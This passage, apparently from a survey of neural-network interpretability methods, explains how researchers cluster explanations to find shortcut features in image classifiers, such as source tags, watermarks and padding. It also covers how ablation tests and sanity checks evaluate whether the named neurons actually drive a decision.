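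Lapuschkin and colleagues first applied the method to a Fisher vector classifier, an older classifier that is not a neural network. The method found four groups among the horse images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 photographs. In one group the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two it relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse".

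The method also found a shortcut in a neural network. Some aeroplane images were padded at the edges to make them square, and the padding was mostly plain blue like the sky. The network had learned to use the padding as evidence for "aeroplane". Researchers had already looked through attribution maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

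*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method to larger datasets. It uses the eigengap to rank classes, so that people can start with those whose images separate most clearly. It also plots the images in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep similar items close together.

### Maps, activations or contributions

The two groups of horse pictures with a source tag differed only in format, with portrait images in one and landscape images in the other. The tag probably ended up in different places once the maps were resized to match, so one feature produced two groups. Two features can also produce one group if they are at the same place, such as the colour and texture of a coat, because their maps are similar.

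Comparing neurons avoids both problems, but it matters which numbers we compare:

| Compared for each image | Images count as similar if | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | The same places mattered | Splitting one feature that appears in different places |
| Neuron activations | The same neurons responded | Grouping by things the network ignored |
| Neuron contributions | The same neurons counted towards the class | Merging images that differ only in where a feature was |

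PURE compares contributions for the same reason, though it separates a neuron's meanings rather than a class's images. The most thorough study of this choice for whole classes concerns a method called PCX.

### Prototypical concept-based explanations

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, describe each group by a prototype, a typical list of neuron contributions. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), works as follows:

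1. For every training image of a class, compute each neuron's relevance to that class and add it up over all positions. Divide the results by the sum of their absolute values, so that they read as shares.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these lists. This describes the class as several overlapping clouds of points, one for each prototype.
3. Compute the same list for a new image and find the cloud it most probably belongs to.
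4. Subtract the prototype from the image's list to see which neurons the network used more or less than usual.

If v is the list for one image, the mixture for a class is

p(v) = Σᵢ λᵢ · N(v; μᵢ, Cᵢ).

Here μᵢ is the centre of cloud i and serves as the prototype, λᵢ is the share of images in that cloud, and N is the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The covariance matrix Cᵢ describes how much each neuron's relevance varies within the cloud and which neurons' relevances vary together. A prototype is an average and may not match any real image, so Dreyer and colleagues display the training image closest to it. They explain the neurons with neuron-conditional maps and RelMax reference images.

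Their main example is a photograph of a flamingo. Some invented numbers show how the comparison works:

| | Feathers | Red colour | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1, standing in water | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Prototype 2, close-up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| New photograph | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Photograph minus prototype 1 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The photograph is 0.28 away from prototype 1 and 0.65 away from prototype 2, so it belongs with the flamingos standing in water. The network relied less on red and more on water for this photograph than for others in that group. This is consistent with the photograph itself, which shows a rather pale flamingo with a lot of water behind it.

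The covariance affects how unusual a difference is. Suppose that in flamingo pictures with water, the share for red has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the share for water has a standard deviation of 0.05. A red share 0.2 below the mean is then ordinary, at one standard deviation, while a water share 0.2 above the mean is very unusual, at four.

Turning relevances into shares makes images comparable but discards the overall strength of the relevances. Contributions of (4, 1, 5) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) give the same shares, even though the evidence for the class is ten times as strong in the first image.

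### Relevances against activations on ImageNet

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevances give better groups than activations. Nobody had marked the true groups within ImageNet's classes, so they used whole classes as stand-ins. They took eight related classes, such as eight breeds of terrier, and fitted one prototype to each. They then measured coverage, which is how often a new image was assigned to its own class's prototype. Guessing would give a coverage of 12.5%.

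The experiment used seven animal families and drew eight classes from each family seven times. Half of the training images were used to fit the prototypes and the other half to test them. A related test added images from five other classes of the same family and used the AUROC to measure how well the mixture identified them as outliers.

The table gives the results for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order, averaged over many layers. All scores are out of 100 except faithfulness, and higher is better:

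| Measure | Relevance | Average activation | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 24.8, 41.6, 36.1 | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 | 55.8, 60.8, 60.2 | 54.3, 57.7, 57.3 |
| Faithfulness | 12.2, 14.2, 7.4 | 11.1, 13.1, 5.9 | 11.9, 12.5, 6.3 |
| Stability | 91.7, 90.6, 96.1 | 98.7, 98.8, 92.8 | 99.3, 99.2, 99.1 |
| Sparseness | 37.1, 36.6, 37.0 | 11.4, 12.2, 24.0 | 7.1, 4.9, 9.8 |

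Relevance was far better at finding the right prototype, but the stand-ins may have favoured it. Relevance starts from the score of one class, so it depends on that class's weights. Suppose images of two breeds both give activations of (1, 1), but the weights are (1, 0) for one breed and (0, 1) for the other. The relevances are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), which distinguishes the breeds even though their activations are the same. When all the images belong to one class, every relevance starts from the same score, so the weights don't provide this clue.

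Relevance may still help within a class, because it shrinks the values of neurons that contribute little to that class. But the gap there could be much smaller than the coverage scores suggest.

To test faithfulness, Dreyer and colleagues set the top-ranked neurons in the nearest prototype to zero, one after another, and recorded how far the class score fell. Ranking neurons by relevance worked better than ranking them by activation in all three networks, but by a modest margin. The two rankings probably share many neurons, because a neuron that is very active on a class's images is often useful for recognising them.

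Prototypes made from activations were often more stable. To measure stability, the researchers computed five prototypes on different subsets of the data, matched them up, and took their cosine similarity. This measure favours prototypes made from activations because they spread their weight almost evenly over the neurons, as their low sparseness shows. Any two prototypes with nearly even weights have a high cosine similarity, even if they come from quite different groups.

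Coverage also depended on the propagation rule. The relevances in the table come from the ε rule. A combination of rules that smooths the maps reached a coverage of only 42 to 57, so readable maps don't guarantee good groups. Activation times gradient matched the ε rule on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 but fell to 50.8 on EfficientNet.

The Gaussian mixture itself added less. K-means, which describes each group by its centre alone, reached a coverage of 55.7, 62.8 and 66.9. The covariance helped most with detecting outliers when there were few prototypes, probably because each Gaussian then had to cover more varied images.

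### What the groups contained

With eight prototypes per class, Dreyer and colleagues found groups of several kinds:

| Class | What set a group apart | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hen | Brown, white or black feathers | Variety of the object |
| Buckeye | Green hulls, or the whole tree | Stage of growth |
| Bald eagle | Flying over water, or sitting on a branch | Pose and surroundings |
| White wolf | Fences | Surroundings |
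| Tennis ball | Dogs | Another object |
| Windsor tie | Blurred pictures | Image quality |
| Tiger cat | Tigers | Wrong label |
| Lacewing | Leopard lacewing butterflies | Wrong label |

The wrong labels probably arose because ImageNet's makers collected images by searching for the class names. A search for "passenger car", meant to find railway carriages, also returned buses and ordinary cars. One group in the class "lynx" contained Blue Lynx Ragdolls, which are domestic cats.

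In the "pickelhaube" class, named after a spiked German helmet, one group consisted of soldiers in uniform whose heads were outside the picture. For this group, neurons for uniforms had high relevance and the neuron for the helmet's dome shape had almost none. Dreyer and colleagues blame random cropping, a common way of varying training images, which sometimes removed the helmet but kept the label.

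The "carton" class contained two shortcuts. The most characteristic neuron of the class's single prototype was one for a grey Chinese watermark. A cluster of images far from that prototype showed cats sitting in boxes. On these images, cat features raised the "carton" score, and the network gave "carton" a high probability. With more prototypes, the cat images got a prototype of their own.

Looking only at outliers would have revealed the cats but not the watermark. The watermark was common enough to be part of the typical pattern, so an image with it looked normal. People need to inspect the prototypes before using them as a standard for new images.

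### Flagging unusual images

Once someone has checked the prototypes, the mixture can flag new images for which the network relies on an unusual set of neurons. Dreyer and colleagues give several examples of correctly classified images with low likelihoods. In one, an ostrich stood behind a fence, and neurons for fences contributed strongly. In another, an ambulance appeared at very low resolution, and a neuron for blur contributed. For an image of a sleeping tiger cat, the closest prototype was a tiger, one of the wrongly labelled images.

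They also tested whether PCX can detect images from unrelated datasets, such as pictures of textures or rooms. They compared it with three established methods. One uses the highest softmax probability, and another, called Energy, combines all the logits into one number. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's activations lie from the usual ones. The table shows the average AUROC over three networks, times 100:

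| Training data | PCX | Energy | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 98.0 | 87.4 | 92.0 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images of ten classes) | 87.2 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet (50 of its classes) | 99.1 | 99.6 | 95.9 | 84.3 |

Energy did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its low average on the bird images comes mostly from EfficientNet, where it scored about 71. It averaged about 96 on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, compared with 98.5 for PCX.

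For these tests, PCX used only one prototype per class. The results therefore support using relevances, but they don't show that dividing a class into groups helps detect unusual images.

An advantage of PCX is that people can find out why it missed something. On ImageNet, it accepted a blurred picture from an unrelated dataset as an ordinary "Windsor tie". The neuron for blur was the most relevant one for both the picture and one of the class's prototypes. The network had evidently learned to associate blur with ties because many training images had a low resolution.

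### Describing an image as a mixture of parts

A ship with both sails and a wheelhouse doesn't fit well into either group of ships. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a class by a set of parts, and each image can contain several of them in different amounts.

One method starts with the images that the network assigns to the class, including images it misclassifies, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. It cuts these images into crops, enlarges each crop to the network's usual input size and records the network's activations, averaged over positions. It then applies non-negative matrix factorisation, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does for a single image, but each row of the matrix represents a crop instead of a position. This gives a list of neuron weights for each feature and a table, U, showing how much of each feature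 is in each crop.

If the ship example were about activations, the parts could simply be P and Q. A ship with (3, 3) would contain three units of each.

For the class "chain saw" in a ResNet-50, the parts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The method also explained why the network had misclassified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". The two most influential parts were dirt and ski trousers. The network had apparently learned the ski trousers part from pictures of people clearing snow.

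Some parts mix several features, because a network's late layers merge the features of a class. Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops that contain the most of such a part and factorise their activations again in an earlier layer. This can split the part into several smaller ones, which people in experiments found more coherent than the original.

Because the factorisation uses only activations, Fel and colleagues calculate the importance of each part separately, with total Sobol indices. They vary the amounts of the parts and compute

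Tₖ = E[Var(Y | all parts except k)] / Var(Y),

where Y is the network's output for the class. The index is the share of the output's variation that disappears, on average, if part k stays fixed as well as all the others. For an output of 2a + b, where a and b vary independently by the same amount, a gets 0.8 and b gets 0.2. An output of 2a − b would give the same two numbers, so the index doesn't show whether a part supports the class or counts against it.

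*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later overview, reports calculations on more than 100,000 images. It found that Sobol indices identified the important parts better than earlier measures in tests that remove parts or add them back. Explanations from CRAFT also helped people predict a network's answers in two of three test scenarios.

CRAFT lists the parts that appear in a class, while PCX shows which combinations of contributions are common. If CRAFT found dogs and tennis balls as separate parts, we would still have to check U to see how often they occur together. PCX's prototypes show this directly, but they need a separate group for every common combination.

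One can also cluster positions instead of whole images or crops. In *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) collected the activations at every position in all the bird images of a small dataset and sorted them into ten clusters. They found heads, tails, long feathers, eyes and a watermark in one cluster, and conclude that the network treats these as related to the bird class. The cluster doesn't show how much each of them contributed, and anyone using it to list bird features would have to remove the watermark by hand.

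### Grouping by shared active neurons

In *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024) record only whether each neuron's activation is above zero. They measure the distance between two images by counting the neurons that are on for one and off for the other.

The method builds a group around one chosen image. It finds the k most similar images, usually 5 to 10 including the chosen one, and looks for neurons that have the same state in all of them. Of these neurons, it keeps the t, usually 9 to 15, whose state is least common in the rest of the data. For example, a neuron that is on in all the similar images scores 0.95 if it is on in 5% of the other images, but only 0.10 if it is on in 90% of them. The group consists of every image in which all t neurons have the same states as in the similar images.

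This gives a short list of neurons for each group, though a neuron can be a channel at a single position. The list can include inactive neurons, so the images in a group may share the absence of a feature. A group can also include images from several classes. One group contained pictures from "oboe", "stage" and "cocktail shaker", which all showed a person holding something like a stick.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on networks trained only to tell cats from dogs. They built groups around 50 random images and checked how many images in each group had the same breed as the chosen one:

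| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups by shared on/off states | 35% | 41% | 35% |
| Nearest images by on/off states | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Nearest images by cosine similarity | 25% | 23% | 28% |
| Nearest images by ordinary distance | 18% | 17% | 28% |

The dataset has 37 breeds, so random groups would do far worse. The networks evidently kept some information about breeds, even though they were trained without breed labels. This is a fairer test of groups within a class than the one for PCX, since the networks were never trained to separate the groups. But no single breed made up most of a typical group.

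The method can also be used to look for the cause of a mistake, by comparing the group with images of the correct class. For a French bulldog that a network took for a Saluki, a slender breed, the selected neurons indicated long legs. This shows how the image differed from ordinary French bulldogs, but not that the neurons caused the mistake, because Chang and colleagues did not select them by their contributions.

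### Cluster paths

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, use k-means to sort training images' activations into numbered clusters at each of several layers. A new image joins the nearest cluster at each layer, and the sequence of cluster numbers, such as 2 → 5 → 1, is its cluster path. Unlike the neuron paths of Wang and colleagues, a cluster path identifies groups of images rather than individual neurons.

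To test the method, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small network on images in which 90% of the cats had a red patch and 90% of the dogs had a blue one. The network reached 96.5% accuracy on similar images but only 54% when the colours were random, so it relied on the patches as a shortcut.

They then used two clusters in each of three layers and three in the last, which allows 24 possible paths. Almost all of the 10,000 images followed one of only three:

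| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Almost all blue |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Almost all red |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed colours |

The paths make the shortcut easy to see, but they couldn't prove on their own that the network relied on colour. The evidence for that is the fall in accuracy with random colours.

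On a task with five hair colours, a second model predicted the network's answer from the path alone in 90% of cases. Kroeger and Bindschaedler call this faithfulness, but it measures how much information the paths contain about the answer, not whether the clusters caused it. They acknowledge that the paths describe correlations. Adding random noise to the images left 96% of the cluster assignments unchanged.

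### How many groups a class has

None of these methods determines a single correct number of groups. Dreyer and colleagues found that a single prototype for space shuttles mixed various positions, while four prototypes separated launches, landings and shuttles on display. For fireboats, using more prototypes separated boats spraying water from boats that weren't. A finer division may be equally correct but suited to a more detailed question.

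Adding prototypes improved coverage and outlier detection and made each prototype sparser, but less stable. The number of prototypes hardly affected faithfulness when the researchers removed all the neurons in order, but faithfulness rose with more prototypes when they removed only the top 10%. A prototype closer to an image is better at identifying the image's few leading neurons, so using more prototypes makes sense if people will read only the top of the list.

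Several rules can suggest a number:

| Rule | How it chooses | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Eigengap | The largest jump between neighbouring eigenvalues | Unclear when groups blend into each other |
| Silhouette score | The number that gives the tightest, best-separated groups | Can't choose a single group |
| Plateau | The smallest number after which predictions stop improving | Depends on the measure of prediction |

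The silhouette score compares an image's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

For the ships with (6, 0) and (0, 6), a is 0 and b is 8.5, so the score is 1, the highest possible. Ji and colleagues use this rule to decide how many meanings a neuron has. The rule needs at least two groups, so it can't show that a class has only one group. The eigengap can show this. If four attribution maps were identical, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the jump right after the first would indicate a single group.

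Kroeger and Bindschaedler use the plateau rule and also limit the number of possible paths. Ten clusters in each of four layers would already give 10,000 paths. Dreyer and colleagues set the number of prototypes by hand and leave an automatic choice to future work.

For an audit, it is sensible to try several numbers of prototypes and see which groups persist. With one prototype, the cats in cartons already appeared as a cluster of outliers, and with more prototypes they formed their own group. This persistence is better evidence that the group is real than a high score at one setting.

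### Small groups

The groups most worth finding are often small. If 98% of a class's images contain a shortcut, the other 2% show whether the network can classify images correctly without it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested whether spectral relevance analysis can find such groups. Most of their datasets had two classes of 500 images each, and in one version only ten of a class's images lacked its usual shortcut.

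They used relevances from inside a ResNet-18 and tried different layers and settings. The table shows the small group in one of the two classes for each dataset. The follicle images come from a real medical dataset with larger groups:

| Task | Shortcut | True size | Size found | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 10 | 11 | 82% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 10 | 12 | 58% |
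| Healthy tissue or cancer | Colour cast of the hospital | 10 | 11 | 73% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 114 | 145 | 63% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 10 | No usable group | |

The worst result was for the people who were not smiling. Ten of them had the watermark that usually appeared with smiling. The group found for them had 30 images, of which only six were correct.

Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, perhaps because the group sizes were so unequal, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots. They knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same groups.

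Sometimes the clusters followed a different feature. In the tissue images, a black bar covering part of a few pictures stood out more than the colour cast. The pictures of blond people separated by background colour instead of gender. These may have been real shortcuts, since both features happened to correlate with a class in the small samples. UMAP also tended to split the large group into several pieces, which someone could easily mistake for separate prediction strategies.

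Small groups are also a problem for PCX, which the study did not include. In a layer with 512 neurons, a covariance matrix has 131,328 different entries. Neither ten images nor the roughly 30 training images per class in CUB-200 can determine them, a limitation Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge. For a small class, k-means or a mixture with simpler covariances is safer, though somewhat worse at detecting outliers.

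### A feature, a viewpoint or a flaw in the data

A clear group shows that some images share a pattern, but people still have to work out what the pattern means. Comparing two prototypes is a good way to start. We would expect the prototypes for flying and sitting eagles to differ in the neurons for pose and surroundings, but to share the neurons for feathers. If the neurons for the object itself contribute to one group and hardly at all to the other, as with the soldiers without helmets, there may be a problem with the labels or the training process.

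Wrong labels are the easiest flaw to confirm, because someone can look at the images, while shortcuts are harder to recognise. For example, neurons for fences contributed to the network's output for one group of white wolf images, presumably taken in zoos. The network therefore used the fences, but it might recognise the same wolves without them. Changing the image can show whether it does. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this approach when they cut out the source tag and pasted it onto an image of a car.

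Whether a feature belongs to a class can also depend on what the class is supposed to mean. The LENS Project, a website that applies CRAFT's approach to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, lists black coffee, foam, latte art and a handle among the features a ResNet-50 uses for "espresso", and describes the handle as a bias. Most espresso cups have handles, so the feature would help on ordinary photographs, but it would be misleading for an empty cup or an espresso in a glass.

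## Testing whether the named neurons drive the decision

Researchers can test whether a classifier uses a particular neuron by changing that neuron, much as they can test whether it uses a source tag in a photograph by cutting out the tag. An attribution only predicts the effect of changing the neuron, so it needs testing. The tests have weaknesses too, partly because a network with altered neurons may behave in ways the intact network never does.

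### What each test can refute

| Test | What researchers do | Result that counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Removal in order | Ablate the neurons one after another, starting with the highest-ranked | The class score falls no faster than in another order |
| Keeping only the named neurons | Ablate all the others | The network no longer gives the same answer |
| Random neurons | Repeat either test with equally many random neurons from the same layer | The result is about the same |
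| Random weights | Replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and explain the decision again | The explanation hardly changes |
| Planted shortcut | Train a network to rely on a known artefact | The explanation misses the artefact |
| Use by people | Ask people to judge the model's behaviour from the explanation | They do no better than guessing |

Removing neurons can miss those that replace each other. If we instead keep only the named neurons, a list can pass the test while leaving out all the evidence against the class. In the three-neuron network, for example, keeping only A and C raises the class score from 1.5 to 2 because B no longer counts against the class.

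A neuron's label needs to be checked separately from its effect on the decision. When Zaigrajew and colleagues edited a volcano out of a picture, the activation of a neuron labelled "volcano" fell to near zero. The drop supports the label, but it doesn't show whether any decision depended on the neuron.

### Removing the most relevant filters first

Achtibat and colleagues ran the removal test on 250 ImageNet images that a VGG-16 had classified with a probability above 50%. In a late layer with 512 filters, they set the filters to zero one after another, starting with the most relevant. They then repeated the test in reverse order:

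| Fall in confidence | Filters removed, most relevant first | Filters removed, least relevant first | Filters that hold this share of the positive relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 14 | 508 | 58 |
| 90% | 16 | 509 | 74 |
| 95% | 20 | 510 | 100 |

The top-ranked filters clearly mattered. But the reverse order starts with filters that count against the class, and removing those usually raises the confidence. The gap between the two orders is therefore larger than a comparison with random filters would give.

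The last column shows that 14 filters can be enough to overturn a decision but too few to explain it. Confidence in the original class can collapse as soon as another class scores higher, even if much of the evidence for the original class remains.

Relevance also predicted which layers mattered. One layer of a ResNet-34 held only 0.6% of the relevance on average, and removing all its channels left more than 80% of the confidence, because skip connections bypass the layer. Removing channels from a layer that held about half of the relevance had a much stronger effect.

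*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) does compare its chosen neurons with random ones, in a test on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. It used a linear classifier to find five neurons whose activations helped predict whether the model's answers were reliable. Ablating any one of them, or forcing its activation to 100 or −100, changed nothing. Ablating all five lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points overall and by 8.3 points on identifying objects, while ablating five random neurons had no effect. The test used only 200 questions, so the overall drop amounts to four fewer correct answers, which is weak evidence that the five neurons together control reliability.

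### The watermark on the safe

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the VGG-16 needed the watermark to recognise the safe. They ranked the filters in a late layer by their relevance at the watermark, then zeroed the top 20 one by one. They recorded the network's confidence in the four classes that had initially scored highest.

The filters helped the network recognise the safe, but they were not decisive. Someone who saw only the attribution map could easily have concluded that the network recognised the watermark instead of the safe.

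This result comes from a single photograph, and Achtibat and colleagues don't report what happens when 20 random filters are removed. It shows that the network could do without the 20 filters they removed, but other filters may also have responded to the watermark. Painting over the watermark would test directly whether the network needed it.

The same kind of test gave a different result for the man in the water whom the network had classified as "swimming trunks". Setting the filters for bare skin to zero quickly lowered the network's confidence in that class, so it did depend on skin to recognise the class.

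Deleting watermark filter 361 might make the network worse at recognising pumas and spider webs, because the filter also detects whiskers and webs. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest correcting the network separately for each class. For example, if a filter feeds directly into the class scores, one can set its weight for "safe" to zero and leave its weight for "puma" unchanged.

### Repairing a model by deleting neurons

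Deleting neurons can also fail because other neurons encode the same shortcut. In the melanoma classifier, a red tint still caused wrong predictions after Dreyer and colleagues had removed 40 neurons.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether a shortcut sits in one part of a network. They planted several shortcuts, including a digit in the corner of each image that usually matched the image's class. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained two copies side by side. The copies shared some blocks, which learned only from clean images. In one copy, the remaining blocks learned from images with the shortcut. The difference in errors on clean images between the two copies showed how much each block contributed.

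No single block accounted for the whole problem in any of the four architectures, which included a vision transformer. Early layers mostly encoded the shortcut, while later layers mostly lost features that would have worked on clean images. Deleting neurons can remove a shortcut's signal but can't restore lost features.

Further training can also undo the effect of a deletion. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), a network lost about 80% of the filters in its most important layers, then recovered to within four percentage points of its original accuracy. If the new training data still contain the shortcut, the network may well learn it again.

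Networks don't always recover when neurons are deleted. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports ablations of neurons grouped by the size of their weights. On CIFAR-10, two ResNets recovered after losing most of the groups. When they lost the group with the largest weights, their accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, and stayed there through 20 rounds of retraining. The neurons were grouped by weight alone, so this doesn't show whether a network can recover from losing neurons with high attributions.

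Suppressing sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons has had some success. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed features for blond hair to improve CLIP's classification of faces by gender. They also suppressed features for writing, which made CLIP harder to fool with misleading words on pictures. Suppression worked best in the middle layers.

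### The black-border study

The border study by Achtibat and colleagues combined a planted shortcut with a test on human participants. They trained one VGG-16 on images in which only 30 classes had a thick black border, so that the border was a clue to the class, and another on images that all had the border, which made it useless for telling classes apart.

They then checked that the shortcut had worked. On the images chosen for the study, cropping out the border lowered the first model's class logit by 31.2% on average and the second model's by 0.3%.

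Each of the 125 participants, recruited online, saw one type of explanation for 14 images, seven from each model. Neuron-level explanations gave the best results, with a true positive rate of 89.1% and a true negative rate of 72.6%.

Participants also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations, shown here as percentages of the highest rating:

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
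|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-conditional maps with reference images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP (estimated Shapley values for parts of the image) | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

The two explanations that people found clearest were among the three least useful, and the most confident group did no better than guessing. So asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it.

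Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have differed in technical training, and that all of them knew which artefact to look for. Finding an unknown shortcut would be harder. They also note that people on the recruitment platform may spend hours on other studies, which can affect their performance.

The neuron-level explanations also included a text label for each neuron, which a labelling program proposed and the researchers refined where necessary. The other groups saw only an attribution map, so the labels may account for part of the benefit.

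### Ablated activations may be unlike any real ones

Suppose a neuron's activation a lies between 4 and 6 on every image, and a later neuron computes ReLU(3 − a). The later neuron is always inactive. If we ablate the first neuron by setting a to 0, the later one outputs 3. With a class weight of −1, it lowers the class score by 3, although this connection never affects the decision on a real image. Replacing a with its mean of 5 keeps the later neuron inactive.

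Li and Janson distinguish two effects of ablating a component, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input, and only this effect measures what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or push later layers into states that never occurred in training.

To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average:

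a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the model's normal output, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference. Any fixed value deletes the same information, so if another value does more damage, the excess comes from spoofing.

In a task for the language model GPT-2-small, this optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, and 33% as much as mean ablation. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the figures may not carry over to neurons in vision models. Zero is a normal value for many ReLU filters, so setting one to zero is probably less disruptive. But setting 20 filters to zero when they usually respond together could still produce an unusual state.

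The objection applies directly to neuron scores and tests that rely on ablation. Pixel maps made by covering parts of an image have a similar problem. Forcing neurons to be active can be just as unnatural. When Joseph and colleagues raised single autoencoder features to very high values, some features had little effect on CLIP's output, possibly because the forced values were too unusual.

Another remedy is to use activations from real images. Achtibat and colleagues did this with a VGG-16 that classifies skin lesions. They copied the activations at the position of a coloured plaster in one photograph into the network as it processed 160 photographs without a plaster. The score for harmless moles rose on average, the score for melanoma fell, and the diagnosis sometimes changed. In 25 other photographs, replacing a plaster's activations with those of plain skin had the opposite effect.

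The copied values were realistic, although their combination with the rest of the image may not have been. The experiment copied every channel at that position, not just the one for coloured plasters, so it shows that the network uses plasters but not how much that channel contributes alone.

### Other neurons can compensate

When researchers ablate part of a language model, later parts often seem to make up for some of the loss. This self-repair can make an ablated neuron look less important than it was. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that a few neurons often accounted for most of the repair in a layer, while many others changed slightly in ways that partly cancelled out.

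*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that the compensating neurons were offsetting part of the ablated neuron's effect before it was removed. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to a score and a later neuron that depends on it subtracts 2, for a total of 2. If we remove the first neuron, the later one stops subtracting, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4. The later neuron has only lost the signal it was offsetting, but it appears to have repaired part of the damage.

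If this explanation is right, multiplying the first neuron's signal by λ should change the contributions to 4λ and −2λ. In Gemma-2-9B-it, a language model, the opposing neuron's contribution did change linearly as λ went from 1 (normal signal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (inverted signal). A line fitted to three of the values predicted the others. We can therefore measure the compensation and account for it.

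Other neurons may compensate for an ablated one, so its ablation score can differ from its direct contribution. If a neuron contributes 4 directly but removing it lowers the output by only 2, the fall of 2 measures what would happen without the neuron. The LLaVA-1.5 test suggests that removing neurons in groups can help when several do similar jobs.

Image classifiers also usually lose little accuracy when a single neuron is removed, according to experiments described in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018). The neurons that responded most selectively to one class were not noticeably more important than the rest, so being easy to name is poor evidence that a neuron matters.

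### Saliency maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the attribution maps. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

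Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when layers were randomized, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and uses no information about the classes.

Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but when they kept the signs, it fell to about zero as soon as the top layers were randomized.

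Those tests covered only pixel maps, but scores for neurons can have the same weakness. Suppose two neurons have activations of 10 and 0.1, and we replace their class weights with random numbers between −1 and 1. The first neuron's contribution will have the larger absolute value about 99.5% of the time because its activation is 100 times as large, though its sign will be random. Rankings by absolute contribution can therefore look stable even when the weights are meaningless.

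Neuron-conditional maps also need the check, because they use relevance propagation to trace the neuron back to the pixels. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that ordinary relevance maps still showed a bird's structure after several blocks of a VGG network had been given random weights. A modified version of relevance propagation removed much of that structure.

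Newer studies have run similar checks on transformers. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), random weights greatly changed the maps of a vision transformer designed to be easier to interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the idea to internal features, comparing trained autoencoders with random ones on four layers of CLIP. CLIP kept its own weights, so the comparison tests whether training the autoencoder added anything. Some trained features in two layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous, so trained features were not always sharply different from random ones.

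An explanation can pass the check and still be wrong, since random numbers would pass too. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of explanations for time series, also cites a finding that results depend on the data used, so the check can't show which method is better.

### Impossibility theorems for attribution

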